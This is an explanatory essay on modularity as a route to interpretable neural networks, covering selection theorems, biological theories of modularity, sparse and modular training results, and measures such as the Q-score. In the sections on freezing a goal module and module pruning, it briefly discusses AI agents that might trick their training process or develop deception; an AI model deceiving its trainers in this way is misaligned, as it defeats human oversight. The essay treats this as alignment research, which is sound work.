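# Modularity as a research bet for making neural networks interpretable

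## Why modular networks might be easier to understand

A module is a group of a system's parts that interact more with one another than with the rest of the system, such as the liver in a body or the gearbox in a car. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, look for modules in artificial neural networks. Nobody designs the inside of such a network, and even its makers struggle to explain how it arrives at its answers. Research that tries to explain this is called interpretability.

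A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and constants are the network's parameters. To train the network, the programmer picks a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network does its task, and runs an algorithm that searches for parameters that make the loss small. Most modern training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. A genetic algorithm imitates evolution instead. It keeps a population of candidate networks or circuits, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

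Both methods use only the score, so neither rewards a tidy internal structure. Natural selection doesn't reward tidiness either, yet organisms have separate organs. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) takes this puzzle from a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon. A protein's subunit still works when biologists fuse it to another protein. Biologists can also swap a bacterium's receptor circuits so that it follows a different chemical, or turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating a few genes. Circuits evolved by genetic algorithms, by contrast, look like a mess, and statistical tests confirm that they are. Wentworth wanted to know what real evolution has that simulated evolution lacks.

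Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin began working on the question in 2022 at AI Safety Camp, which brings new collaborators together online, with Wentworth as their mentor. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later funded them to continue, according to *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (McDougall, 2022), which collects their five posts. They published "Theories of Modularity in the Biological Literature" and "Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity" on 4 April 2022, after about ten weeks of part-time work. According to LessWrong's *Modularity* page, "Ten experiments in modularity, which we'd like you to run!" followed on 16 June, "What Is The True Name of Modularity?" on 1 July, and "Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features" on 27 August.

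The three never wrote their reasoning out as a numbered argument, but the bet depends on four claims:

1. People can understand a system of weakly interacting parts one part at a time.
2. Some selection processes produce such systems and others do not, so modularity has causes.
3. Researchers can find those causes, state them as general theorems and use them in training.
4. The modules that result will match concepts people already have, and one of them may hold an AI agent's goals.

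### Understanding a system part by part

Weak interaction between modules reduces the number of cases someone has to study. Twenty on/off switches have 2²⁰ joint settings, a little over a million. If the switches fall into four groups of five that work independently, each group can be studied separately, which takes only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 settings in total. Real modules exchange signals, so someone must also study the connections between them, but the reduction is still very large when there are few connections.

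Interpretability researchers who never mention organs or evolution use the same reasoning. A 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series from the AI company Anthropic, argues that researchers must somehow break a network's activations (the outputs of its neurons for a given input) into pieces that a person can understand independently. How to do this was still a core open problem in 2025, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

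A module with few connections to other modules can still be hard to understand. Dividing the network then shows researchers only where each module begins and ends. That still helps if the modules are small or can be divided further, but it helps much less if a capable network has an enormous number of them. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, expected that anyone who tried to turn a human-level AI into readable code would find "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many modules and too many interactions for any team to follow.

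### Causes, and theorems about them

The contrast between organisms and bred circuits is decent evidence that modularity depends on how selection works, though neither group is uniformly modular or non-modular. Wentworth lists the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, as a biological structure whose pieces mostly lack any obvious separate function. The two posts of 4 April differ on trained networks. The literature review describes current machine learning systems as highly non-modular, while the project introduction says modern deep networks show some modular structure. They differ partly because nobody had a measure of modularity they trusted.

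Bushnaq accepted that modularity arises partly because physics is local. Heart cells, for example, sit next to each other because distant cells cannot easily interact. But Bushnaq denied that this could be the only cause, since designs inside a computer, where distance does not hinder interaction, sometimes come out modular too. Wentworth favoured the theory of modularly varying goals, on which a system becomes modular when one part of its task keeps changing while the rest stays the same, but the team mostly failed to replicate the main experiment behind it.

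They hoped to state an answer as a selection theorem, an idea from Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about what kind of agent a selection process, such as evolution, training or market competition, tends to produce across a broad class of environments. "Kind" covers the agent's components, what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical material or parameters. Wentworth's standard example is the family of coherence theorems. These theorems show that if no other betting strategy does at least as well as an agent's own in every case and better in some, the agent behaves as if it assigned each outcome a probability and a utility and chose the action with the highest expected utility.

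A reviewer of Wentworth's post, writing as DragonGod, compared the ambition of selection theorems with complexity theory. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least roughly n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer runs it. A selection theorem for modularity would be similarly general, stating which kinds of optimiser and environmental variation should lead to modules. DragonGod also had a reservation about coherence theorems, which assume preferences that are complete, never change and do not depend on the path taken. Neither people nor financial markets fit that description well.

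Another difficulty for the modularity project is that coherence theorems constrain only how an agent behaves. An agent can behave as if it had probabilities and utilities without storing either in any particular place, so a theorem of this type could be correct without making the network any easier to understand. The team needed results about internal structure, which are harder to find.

Even if they had one, using it in training might reduce performance. Bushnaq observed that many early networks mix everything together and reach a lower loss than designs with a specialised part for each subtask. If that held for large networks, developers would have to give up some capability to make their networks easier to understand, and a competitor might not. Developers might still consider this trade-off because two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially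 different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Tests of behaviour alone will then miss the difference. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) later put this point at the centre of its argument. It proposes learning how structure in the data shapes structure in the model, which is close to what the 2022 team wanted from its theorems.

### Why modules might match human concepts

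A network could divide neatly into modules that people can't understand. The main reason to expect understandable modules was the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It claims that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. It also claims that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

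A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. When balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon wipes out every detail of their starting positions, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume remain predictable. Once such summaries are known, distant parts of the world are statistically independent of one another.

McDougall, Bushnaq and Griffin thought these summaries were the interfaces between parts of an environment that can change separately, as temperature can change while the terrain stays the same. If a system develops modules that match these parts, and people divide the environment in the same way, then the system's modules should correspond to human concepts.

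This argument has weaknesses. Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and wrote that even the tools for testing it did not yet exist. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) supplied formal proofs for several of his results, but also criticised the agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment. A larger problem is that the hypothesis concerns which concepts a system learns, not where in the system they sit. A network might have exactly the human concept of a tree and spread it thinly over every neuron. Thane Ruthenis, in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (2022), nevertheless took the hypothesis to predict that trained models, like all software, must consist of specialised modules. A programmer who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, a database engine, replied that he doubted it.

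### The frozen goal

The hope most directly relevant to safety was that an agent's goals might have their own module. People seem to keep their goals somewhat separate from their beliefs and planning, at least when they reason abstractly. The project introduction asks whether trained agents do the same and whether training could encourage it, then sketches how someone might use the answer.

Developers would first train an AI to a low level of capability, where it cannot do much harm or trick its training process and where they can still understand it with their tools. They would align it by trial and error, then find the part that holds its goals and freeze the parameters there. They would then resume training on all the other parameters until the AI reached superintelligence. Because the growing network might develop new goals elsewhere and stop using the frozen ones, the developers would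 also have to shape this second phase so that using the frozen module always remained the better option.

A reader objected that the freezing adds nothing. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about how training can create agents with goals of their own, describes a system settling into alignment or deception at some stage before superintelligence. If the first phase has produced an agent whose values will generalise correctly, the reader argued, further training should not change them. Bushnaq answered that this is true only of an agent clever enough to protect its goals, which requires understanding its training environment, gradient descent and its own parameters. The plan starts from an agent too limited to trick its trainers, and so probably too limited to tell them how to preserve its values. He would not want a security strategy to depend on an agent becoming able to give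 that help before it becomes able to trick them.

Bushnaq's argument is the stronger one in that exchange, but the plan has a problem that neither of them raised. Freezing a module's parameters does not fix what the module responds to. If the module scores situations using signals from the agent's model of the world, and training rebuilds that model, the frozen module may start giving high scores to different situations. The authors wrote that they highly doubted the plan would work, and offered it as a story about why such foundational work matters. They had a much smaller experiment in mind, in which an agent moves around a simple two-dimensional world. Its objectives would change during training while the navigation skills they require stayed the same, and the experiment would test whether the network develops a separate part for the objective. They expected even this experiment to be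 many months away.

### Filan's and Ngo's versions

Daniel Filan was one of two other researchers who had already connected modularity with safety. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), he wanted developers to be able to determine, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He thought this called for mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a network's internal workings well enough to know how it behaves on any input. Most interpretability work explained one output at a time. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes mechanistic transparency as running a procedure on a network that returns readable pseudocode. Filan hoped to regularise networks for transparency by adding a term to the loss that favours understandable solutions, "with little or no cost to performance". In the comments on the post, he said his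 own research was on making networks modular and detecting their modules.

Filan expected little loss of performance because networks often perform well under tight constraints, and because many different models perform about equally well, so some of them should be interpretable. One commenter objected that having many good models doesn't guarantee an interpretable one, just as having many NBA players doesn't guarantee a short one. The commenter's stronger objection concerned a paper Filan had cited, in which researchers trained networks to resemble small decision trees. On a speech-sound task where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75. Filan conceded the first point and called the evidence suggestive.

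Filan and the commenter also argued about how much it would cost to understand a network. The commenter estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while the work that had gone into understanding one took ten person-years and cost $2.5 million, a ratio of 50,000 to one. The effort might grow in proportion to network size if the modules were tidy, and faster if they weren't. Filan answered with the scaling laws of the day, in which loss fell as C^−0.05 when limited by compute C and as N^−0.08 when limited by the number of parameters N. Setting the two equal makes C grow as N^1.6. Training cost therefore grows faster than network size, so the cost of understanding could also grow somewhat faster than size without becoming a larger share of the total. The commenter accepted the estimate, but it only keeps the ratio from getting worse, and nobody would pay for understanding at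 anything like 50,000 to one. Filan's case therefore depends on the cost per module falling a long way as researchers learn what to look for, which he expected.

In "Emergent modularity and safety" (October 2021), Richard Ngo suggested that modularity could help developers even if they didn't understand each module in detail. He started from neuroscience, where researchers have tied skills such as language to regions of the brain without knowing in detail how those regions work. He was interested in modularity that emerges when a single network trains, rather than modularity that engineers build in by joining several networks with different training objectives. If the clusters of connections in a trained network turned out to carry out distinct functions, developers could look for the one responsible for deception, for example, and set its weights to zero, which he called module pruning.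 Retraining might then restore the useful abilities without fully rebuilding the dangerous one. He also raised the idea of training an agent to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour would collect in a module that could be removed.

Pruning avoids the worry about tangled modules, because researchers can delete a part without understanding it. But it depends even more on the boundaries between modules being in the right place. If a network uses some of the same neurons for deception and, for example, for modelling what other people believe, removing deception damages the other ability, and retraining to repair the damage may restore both. Ngo considered the evidence mixed. Chris Olah and colleagues had found groups of neurons in an image classifier that carry out functions a person can recognise, but also single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One reader doubted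 the comparison with brains altogether, arguing that neurons in a brain cluster because communicating with nearby neurons takes fewer resources than communicating with distant ones, while a standard network layer connects every neuron to every neuron in the next and has no similar pressure to cluster.

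## What makes a system modular: theories from biology and attempts to test them

Lorenz, Jeng and Deem note in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) that modular designs are only a tiny fraction of those available to evolution and are often not the best performers. Selection for performance alone should therefore rarely produce one, and biologists disagree about what else causes modularity to evolve. McDougall, Bushnaq and Griffin reviewed four theories and considered how to test each on neural networks.

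### Modularly varying goals

The team began with the leading theory, modularly varying goals. An animal's food supply may change while the terrain stays the same. If the animal's digestion works separately from its muscles, evolution can alter one without disrupting the other, so repeated environmental changes of this kind should favour separate organs.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published the main evidence in 2005. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve small neural networks on the retina task, in which the input is an image four pixels wide and two pixels high. Under a fixed goal, the network had to detect whether the image had one kind of pattern on the left and another on the right. Under varying goals, the task repeatedly switched between this and detecting whether there was a pattern on at least one side. The fixed goal produced non-modular networks, while the varying goals produced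 networks with one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs. Only the final part had to change when the goal switched. Evolved logic circuits showed the same contrast. Systems that started out modular quickly lost their modularity under a fixed goal, according to Lorenz and colleagues, and goals that varied at random produced no modules.

To explain the effect, the 2022 team first defined a modular change of task. Suppose training switches between two losses, L₁ and L₂. The switch is modular if some network N₁ does well on L₁, some network N₂ does well on L₂, and the two differ only in the parameters of one module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, an optimiser starting from N₁ has only a tenth of the dimensions to search.

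Reducing the number of parameters can greatly shrink the search. The retina networks in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) have 129 parameters with five possible values each, which gives 5¹²⁹, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. With about a tenth as many parameters, 13, there are only 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. Real optimisers don't try every combination, so the reduction helps them less. The team guessed that the number of steps gradient descent needs near a minimum grows somewhere between √D and D, where D is the number of parameters. Cutting D to a tenth would then make gradient descent about three to ten times faster.

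The team later noticed a gap in this argument. The argument shows that a modular network adapts faster than a typical tangled one, but some unusual tangled network may need to change fewer parameters than the modular one. If the same switch happens repeatedly, selection favours whichever network makes that switch fastest, even if it isn't modular.

A reader also found a problem with the definition. Networks can often do a task with about 10% of their parameters, so for almost any two tasks, one can switch between them by changing that 10% and leaving the idle 90% alone. The definition would count this switch as modular. The team accepted the objection and hoped to exclude idle parameters by measuring how much a module affects the output.

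Their attempt to replicate the retina experiment mostly failed. The networks came out non-modular under both fixed and varying goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection strategy the team tried. They used simpler rules than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce, and they left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to program. They argued that an effect general enough to explain biology shouldn't depend on such details. That is reasonable, but the failure could still mean that their algorithm couldn't find modular solutions at all. They later listed ten experiments for someone to run, and the third is to repeat the logic-circuit study, for which Kashtan still had the code and was happy to share it.

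Alternating goals can probably increase modularity, but the effect looks fragile. The closest thing to an independent replication is a study by Clune and colleagues that predates the team's attempt. It also alternated the two retina questions, and modularity rose, though the effect weakened when the switches came too slowly. The simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets of gene networks, and modularity did not rise under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target genes took part in the change.

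Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. The organism is a matrix A that turns an input vector v into an output Av. Its fitness falls as its error grows and, slightly, as the sum of the squares of its entries grows. The matrix is modular if separate groups of inputs feed separate groups of outputs.

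A two-by-two matrix shows how varying goals can favour modularity. Suppose the goal is to map (1, 1) to itself, with a penalty on the sum of the squared entries. A matrix with ½ in all four places does this with a sum of 1. The identity matrix, in which each input feeds only its own output, also does it, but with a sum of 2, so a fixed goal favours the matrix that mixes its inputs. Suppose the goal now alternates with mapping (1, −1) to itself. The matrix of halves gives (0, 0), and only the identity meets both goals. If the alternation stops, the penalty pulls the matrix back towards mixing its inputs. Kashtan and colleagues likewise found that modularity declines once goals stop varying. The retina task is harder because no single network can answer both "and" and "or" correctly, so the network has to keep changing.

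### Specialisation and direct selection

One reader thought that alternating goals were an odd model of nature. A soil microbe that lives for a week may be born in winter or in summer, but its descendants could evolve a sensor that detects the season and switches on the right behaviour, instead of evolving afresh every season. The team replied that this case fits a different theory, specialisation, according to which modules form when parts of a system take on separate jobs, even if the environment never changes.

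In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that regulate one another. Selection favoured networks that could produce new patterns of gene activity in addition to an old one. Modularity rose as a by-product, and each module consisted of genes whose activity changed together. Links between such a group and the other genes cause interference, because a change in one disturbs the other.

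The team objected that the study covered only one evolutionary setting and that nobody seemed to have followed it up. They planned no test because they thought modularly varying goals captured the core of the theory. However, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* did follow up the study. Selection favoured one pattern for 2,000 generations, then two patterns for another 8,000. Modularity increased more when connections were sparse or when random disturbances often altered the network's starting state.

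The team may have dismissed specialisation too quickly. A gene network in these simulations has to produce both patterns, while a retina network can forget "and" as it learns "or". A large language model is more like the gene networks, because it has to do thousands of tasks with the same weights.

The theory of direct selection holds that modularity enables some adaptation that would otherwise be practically out of reach. A network that learns two unrelated tasks tends to grow useless connections between them, which are hard to unlearn. In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (2001), Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi let simulated organisms inherit their architecture as well as their weights, so that the organisms could avoid this interference. The team objected that the researchers had chosen the helpful architecture themselves, and so had not explained how evolution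 would find it. The theory also implies that some tasks should be solvable only by modular networks, yet genetic algorithms keep solving tasks with non-modular ones.

Lorenz and colleagues describe a version of the theory, from the biologists Rainey and Cooper, that needs no designer. Bacteria can take up DNA released by dead cells of another lineage. A cell with a modular genome can use the foreign genes without disrupting its own, so selection favours modularity directly. Gradient descent has no such exchange between networks, so this version is hard to apply to modern training.

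### The cost of connections

Connections take up energy, material and time. A system that must supply these resources should keep only the connections it needs, and if long connections use more resources than short ones, parts that interact heavily should also end up close together.

Clune and colleagues tested this on the retina task with a goal that never changed. In 50 trials they selected networks for performance alone. In another 50 they also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, which counted only a quarter of the time. Each trial ran for 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000 networks. They measured modularity with the Q-score, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The best networks had a median Q-score of 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When they split each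 network into its two most distinct modules, the left and right pixels fell into different modules in 56% of the trials with the connection cost and in none of the trials without it.

The connection cost did not reduce performance. The median network evolved with the cost answered every image correctly, compared with 98% of images for the median network evolved without it. Clune and colleagues then took networks that had mastered the "and" question and switched them once to the "or" question. Networks evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the switch was from "or" to "and", the medians were 12 and 222.5.

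The team's project introduction described the cost as a limit on the total number of connections. Clune and colleagues also tried basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length, and this produced modules too. Modularity stayed high when they shuffled the positions of the input pixels, so the result doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels belonging to the same subtask. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a connection cost also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy.

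The cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that requires information from all eight pixels at once and has no natural parts. This finding is less welcome for interpretability, because it means a network can have modules that correspond to no division in its task.

The team doubted that connection costs were the main cause in biology, because these costs don't seem to matter much in some kinds of signalling, such as between molecules in bacteria. They found the cost of distance more convincing, for the reason Bushnaq gave about heart cells. Anyone who only wants modular networks can ignore this dispute and add a connection penalty to the loss, but the form of the penalty matters. In the two-by-two example, a penalty on squared entries is lower for the tangled matrix. A penalty on absolute values is the same for both matrices, since each adds up to 2. A penalty per connection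 is lower for the identity, which has two nonzero entries instead of four.

### Goals that never repeat

Clune and colleagues' experiment, which switched goals only once, gave the team a possible explanation for their own failed replication. Modular networks coped better with a switch they had never met, but the 2005 experiment had repeated the same switch over and over. The team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same subtasks, and never using a goal twice.

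For experiment 1 they suggested showing a network two handwritten digits, x and y, and training it to output ax + by, with a and b changing during training. The network never sees a and b, which affect it only through the loss. A reader who tried this trained some networks on x + y throughout. For others he drew a and b from the nonzero integers between −8 and 8, changed them every 10 passes through the data, and set both to 1 for the last 10 of 100 passes.

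He then replaced one digit in the image and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. In a modular network, the part that reads the other digit should not change. The relative change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs each. Once or twice, training with varying goals failed completely. He was not satisfied with the measure, which also falls when the activations gain a large constant part, even if the network is no more modular.

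Another weakness of the task is that varying a and b forces the network to store two numbers, but doesn't force it to store each digit separately. A network that stores x + y and x − y can adapt to any change in a and b by adjusting its last two weights, just as a network that stores x and y can, because ax + by = ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y).

Experiment 5 tests whether varying goals still work when one subtask depends on another, for example when the pattern on the left determines what to look for on the right. Experiment 8 adds fresh random noise to the images and labels each time the network sees them. A large network can fit even the noise in a fixed training set, whereas an organism has to discard most of what reaches its senses. The team suspected that having to discard information would make networks sparser and so more modular.

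Experiment 6 tests whether networks become more modular because they have more parameters. A reader had suggested that several small parts are easier to train than one large network. The team answered that an optimiser uses only the total loss, so if one module works and another fails, the optimiser may well spoil the working one. But with enough parameters, their interactions might become so hard to tune that an optimiser succeeds only by setting most of those interactions to zero. This would explain why tiny networks turn out non-modular while organisms and large modern networks look modular, although how modular the modern networks are depends on the measure.

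### Training networks to be modular or sparse

Researchers can also encourage modularity directly in training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes two early ways to do this, rewarding a network for dividing into clusters and starting it with clusters already in place. Both reduced accuracy only slightly in simple layered networks.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, in effect carried out experiment 4, the team's proposal for giving each neuron a position and penalizing distance. For every connection, they added its length times the absolute value of its weight to the loss. They also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the connections, because gradient descent alone can leave a neuron stuck in the wrong place. When two outputs depended on separate pairs of inputs, the network visibly split into two independent halves. Accuracy on handwritten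 digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the loss on three formula-fitting tasks rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11.

Visible modules did not always have separate functions. A network that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compared this to majority voting, though a majority vote among three should usually give the same result after one voter is removed. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do.

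Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to form clusters that do not interact. The circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a given task, became smaller. But Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that the clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks. This counts against the hope that modules produced by training will match concepts people already have.

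The best evidence for readable circuits comes from a method that limits the number of connections without explicitly encouraging modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers with the same loss on the training text.

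One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Another counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would make the model fail. The lists did, and they also made dense models of similar ability fail. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a diagram of it would be.

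However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Filan had expected only a small loss of performance. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but it remained difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, which is not true of dense models.

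Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, wanted to remove abilities rather than understand them. They added a small module to a transformer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Training on text labeled "virology" always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge.

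A model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means equal performance. On children's stories, a small model of this kind scored 0.95 on the special topics it kept and 0.94 on general text. Separate models that had never seen the removed topics scored 0.96 on both. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method's results stayed close to those of separate training. When an attacker retrained a model on about half a million tokens (word fragments) of a deleted subject, the knowledge was about as hard to recover as in a model that had never seen the subject. When half the labels were missing, the method removed subjects much better than filtering the training data did. Models scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 with filtering.

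This method comes close to Ngo's module pruning and takes a small fraction of the compute that sparse transformers need. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, though, and Anthropic had not applied it to its production models by July 2026. The method works because developers decide in advance what each module is for. It does not constrain how a module represents what it learns, so each module may be as hard to interpret as any other network. It also needs texts that someone can label by subject. Virology papers are easy to label, but it is hard to see which texts would gather deception, or an agent's goals, into one module. Roland and colleagues add that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

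## How to tell whether a network has modules

A claim that some penalty or changing goal makes networks modular is only as reliable as the measure of modularity it uses. Most of the evolution experiments used the Q-score. McDougall, Bushnaq and Griffin also started with it because they had nothing better, but they soon began looking for a replacement.

### Counting connections

The Q-score applies to a network and a proposed division of its nodes into modules. It is the fraction of connections that lie inside modules, minus the fraction expected there if someone rewired the network at random while leaving each node with as many connections as before. In symbols,

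Q = Σᵢ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²],

where m is the total number of connections, eᵢ is the number inside module i, and dᵢ is the sum, over the nodes in module i, of how many connections each node has.

Suppose two triangles are joined by a single connection, and each triangle is treated as a module. Six of the network's seven connections then lie inside modules. Each triangle has two nodes with two connections and one node with three, so these counts add up to dᵢ = 7, which is half of 2m = 14. The chance term is (½)² + (½)² = ½, and Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one module gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0, as it would for any undivided network.

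To score a network rather than one division of it, researchers search for the division with the highest Q. Even random networks can then score well, as *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* points out, because some groups of nodes will be well connected by luck. The score also grows with the size of the network. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, therefore used a normalised form:

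Qₘ = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Q_rand is the average score of random networks whose nodes have the same numbers of connections as the real one. Q_max is the highest possible score, estimated as 1 − 1/M for a network with M modules. Six nodes with the same numbers of connections as those in the two triangles can form 54 different networks, whose best scores average about 0.185. The two triangles score 0.357, and Q_max is 0.5 for two modules, so Qₘ = (0.357 − 0.185)/(0.5 − 0.185), or about 0.55.

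Parter and colleagues calculated Qₘ for the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species, in which the nodes are chemicals and the connections are reactions. Species from more variable habitats had more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63. Those species also have larger networks, and the correlation fell to 0.24 when the researchers controlled for size. In species from variable habitats, most modules each matched a single metabolic function, such as making amino acids. Qₘ can evidently find meaningful parts in a network where each connection stands for something definite.

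To apply the Q-score to a neural network, researchers usually treat the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection, but a nonzero weight may have no effect. Many neurons output zero unless their total input is positive. If such a neuron has three inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 1, and a constant of −5, it never fires. The Q-score still counts its weights as connections because the calculation leaves out the constant. Similarly, if two neurons always have the same output, and a third neuron adds one and subtracts the other, the two inputs cancel, but the score still counts two strong connections.

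Even where the connections do carry signals, a high score doesn't guarantee a division of labour. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes experiments that varied the number of connections between two sub-networks, each with its own subtask. The sub-networks specialised strongly only when there were extremely few connections between them. They could show little or no specialisation at Q = 0.35, which is nearly the score of the two triangles and not far below the maximum of 0.5.

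### What a better measure has to do

"What Is The True Name of Modularity?" takes its title from Wentworth, who uses "true name" for a definition that captures a concept well enough to hold in cases its writer didn't anticipate. The team first listed the conditions that a true name for modularity would have to satisfy.

A modularity score should be relative to a particular division into modules, and the natural division is the one with the highest score. The score should be lowest when every possible pair of modules shares the same amount of information, and highest when the modules exchange no information, excluding the trivial division into one module. It should also work at several levels, because an organ is a module of a body and a cell is a module of an organ. Finally, it should depend on the flow of information, not on the wiring. The Q-score more or less meets these requirements except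 the last.

The team preferred to define modules by information rather than wiring because they suspected that modules correspond to abstractions, the compact summaries of information described by the natural abstraction hypothesis. They admitted that this was a guess. Using information also has a practical advantage, because a measure based on wiring has to change with the type of network, and a score designed for image classifiers may be meaningless for a transformer. The case for wiring is that training changes it directly, so parameters seem the obvious basis for a theorem about what training selects.

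### Measuring the flow of information

The count of numbers that pass between two neurons is a poor measure of how much information those numbers carry. If a neuron reacts only to whether its input is above zero, and the input is above zero half the time, the signal carries 1 bit. If the input is above zero nine times in ten, the signal carries only 0.47 bits, because it is easier to predict.

The standard tool for comparing two signals is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For neurons B and C it is

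I(B:C) = Σ P(b) P(c | b) log₂ [P(c | b) / P(c)],

summed over all values b and c. It is zero if knowing B never changes the probabilities for C.

Two parts of a network can have high mutual information without passing any information to each other, which makes it difficult to identify modules by this measure. Suppose a network has to report the number of ducks and the number of shadows in a picture, and ducks cast many of the shadows. The network might count ducks and shadows in two completely separate streams. The streams would still have high mutual information, because pictures with many ducks tend to have many shadows.

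Subtracting the information that B and C both share with the input A doesn't help measure how much B passes to C. In an ordinary network the input determines everything that follows, so all the information B and C have in common is also in A, and the subtraction always leaves zero. Suppose A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to the original number. The subtraction leaves zero because C could in principle have done the division itself, even though in any ordinary sense it received the answer from B.

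The team's solution was to intervene, that is, to set B to a chosen value whatever the input and see how C responds. They wrote this as do(B=b) and put it into the formula in place of the ordinary condition:

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B=b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B=b)) / P(c)].

One proposal is to run the network normally and record how often B takes each value, then run it again with B set to values that have the same frequencies but are unrelated to the input.

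A coin toss shows how the new measure differs from mutual information. Let A be a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let B copy A. If C also copies A directly, B and C always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But setting B by hand doesn't affect C, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the new measure is log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0. If C copies B instead, setting B determines C, and the new measure is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, the same as the mutual information. The team wanted a measure that gives 0 in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

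The measure fails on a slightly harder case. This calculation is new and does not come from the post. Let B copy A as before, but let C be A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they agree. In normal running they always agree, so C is always 0. If B is set independently of A, they differ half the time, so P(c | do(B=b)) = ½ for both values of C. If P(c) comes from the normal run, then P(C=1) = 0, the formula divides by zero, and the measure is infinite. If P(c) comes from the run with interventions, it is ½, and the measure is log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0. But C does depend on B, because flipping B flips C for any fixed A.

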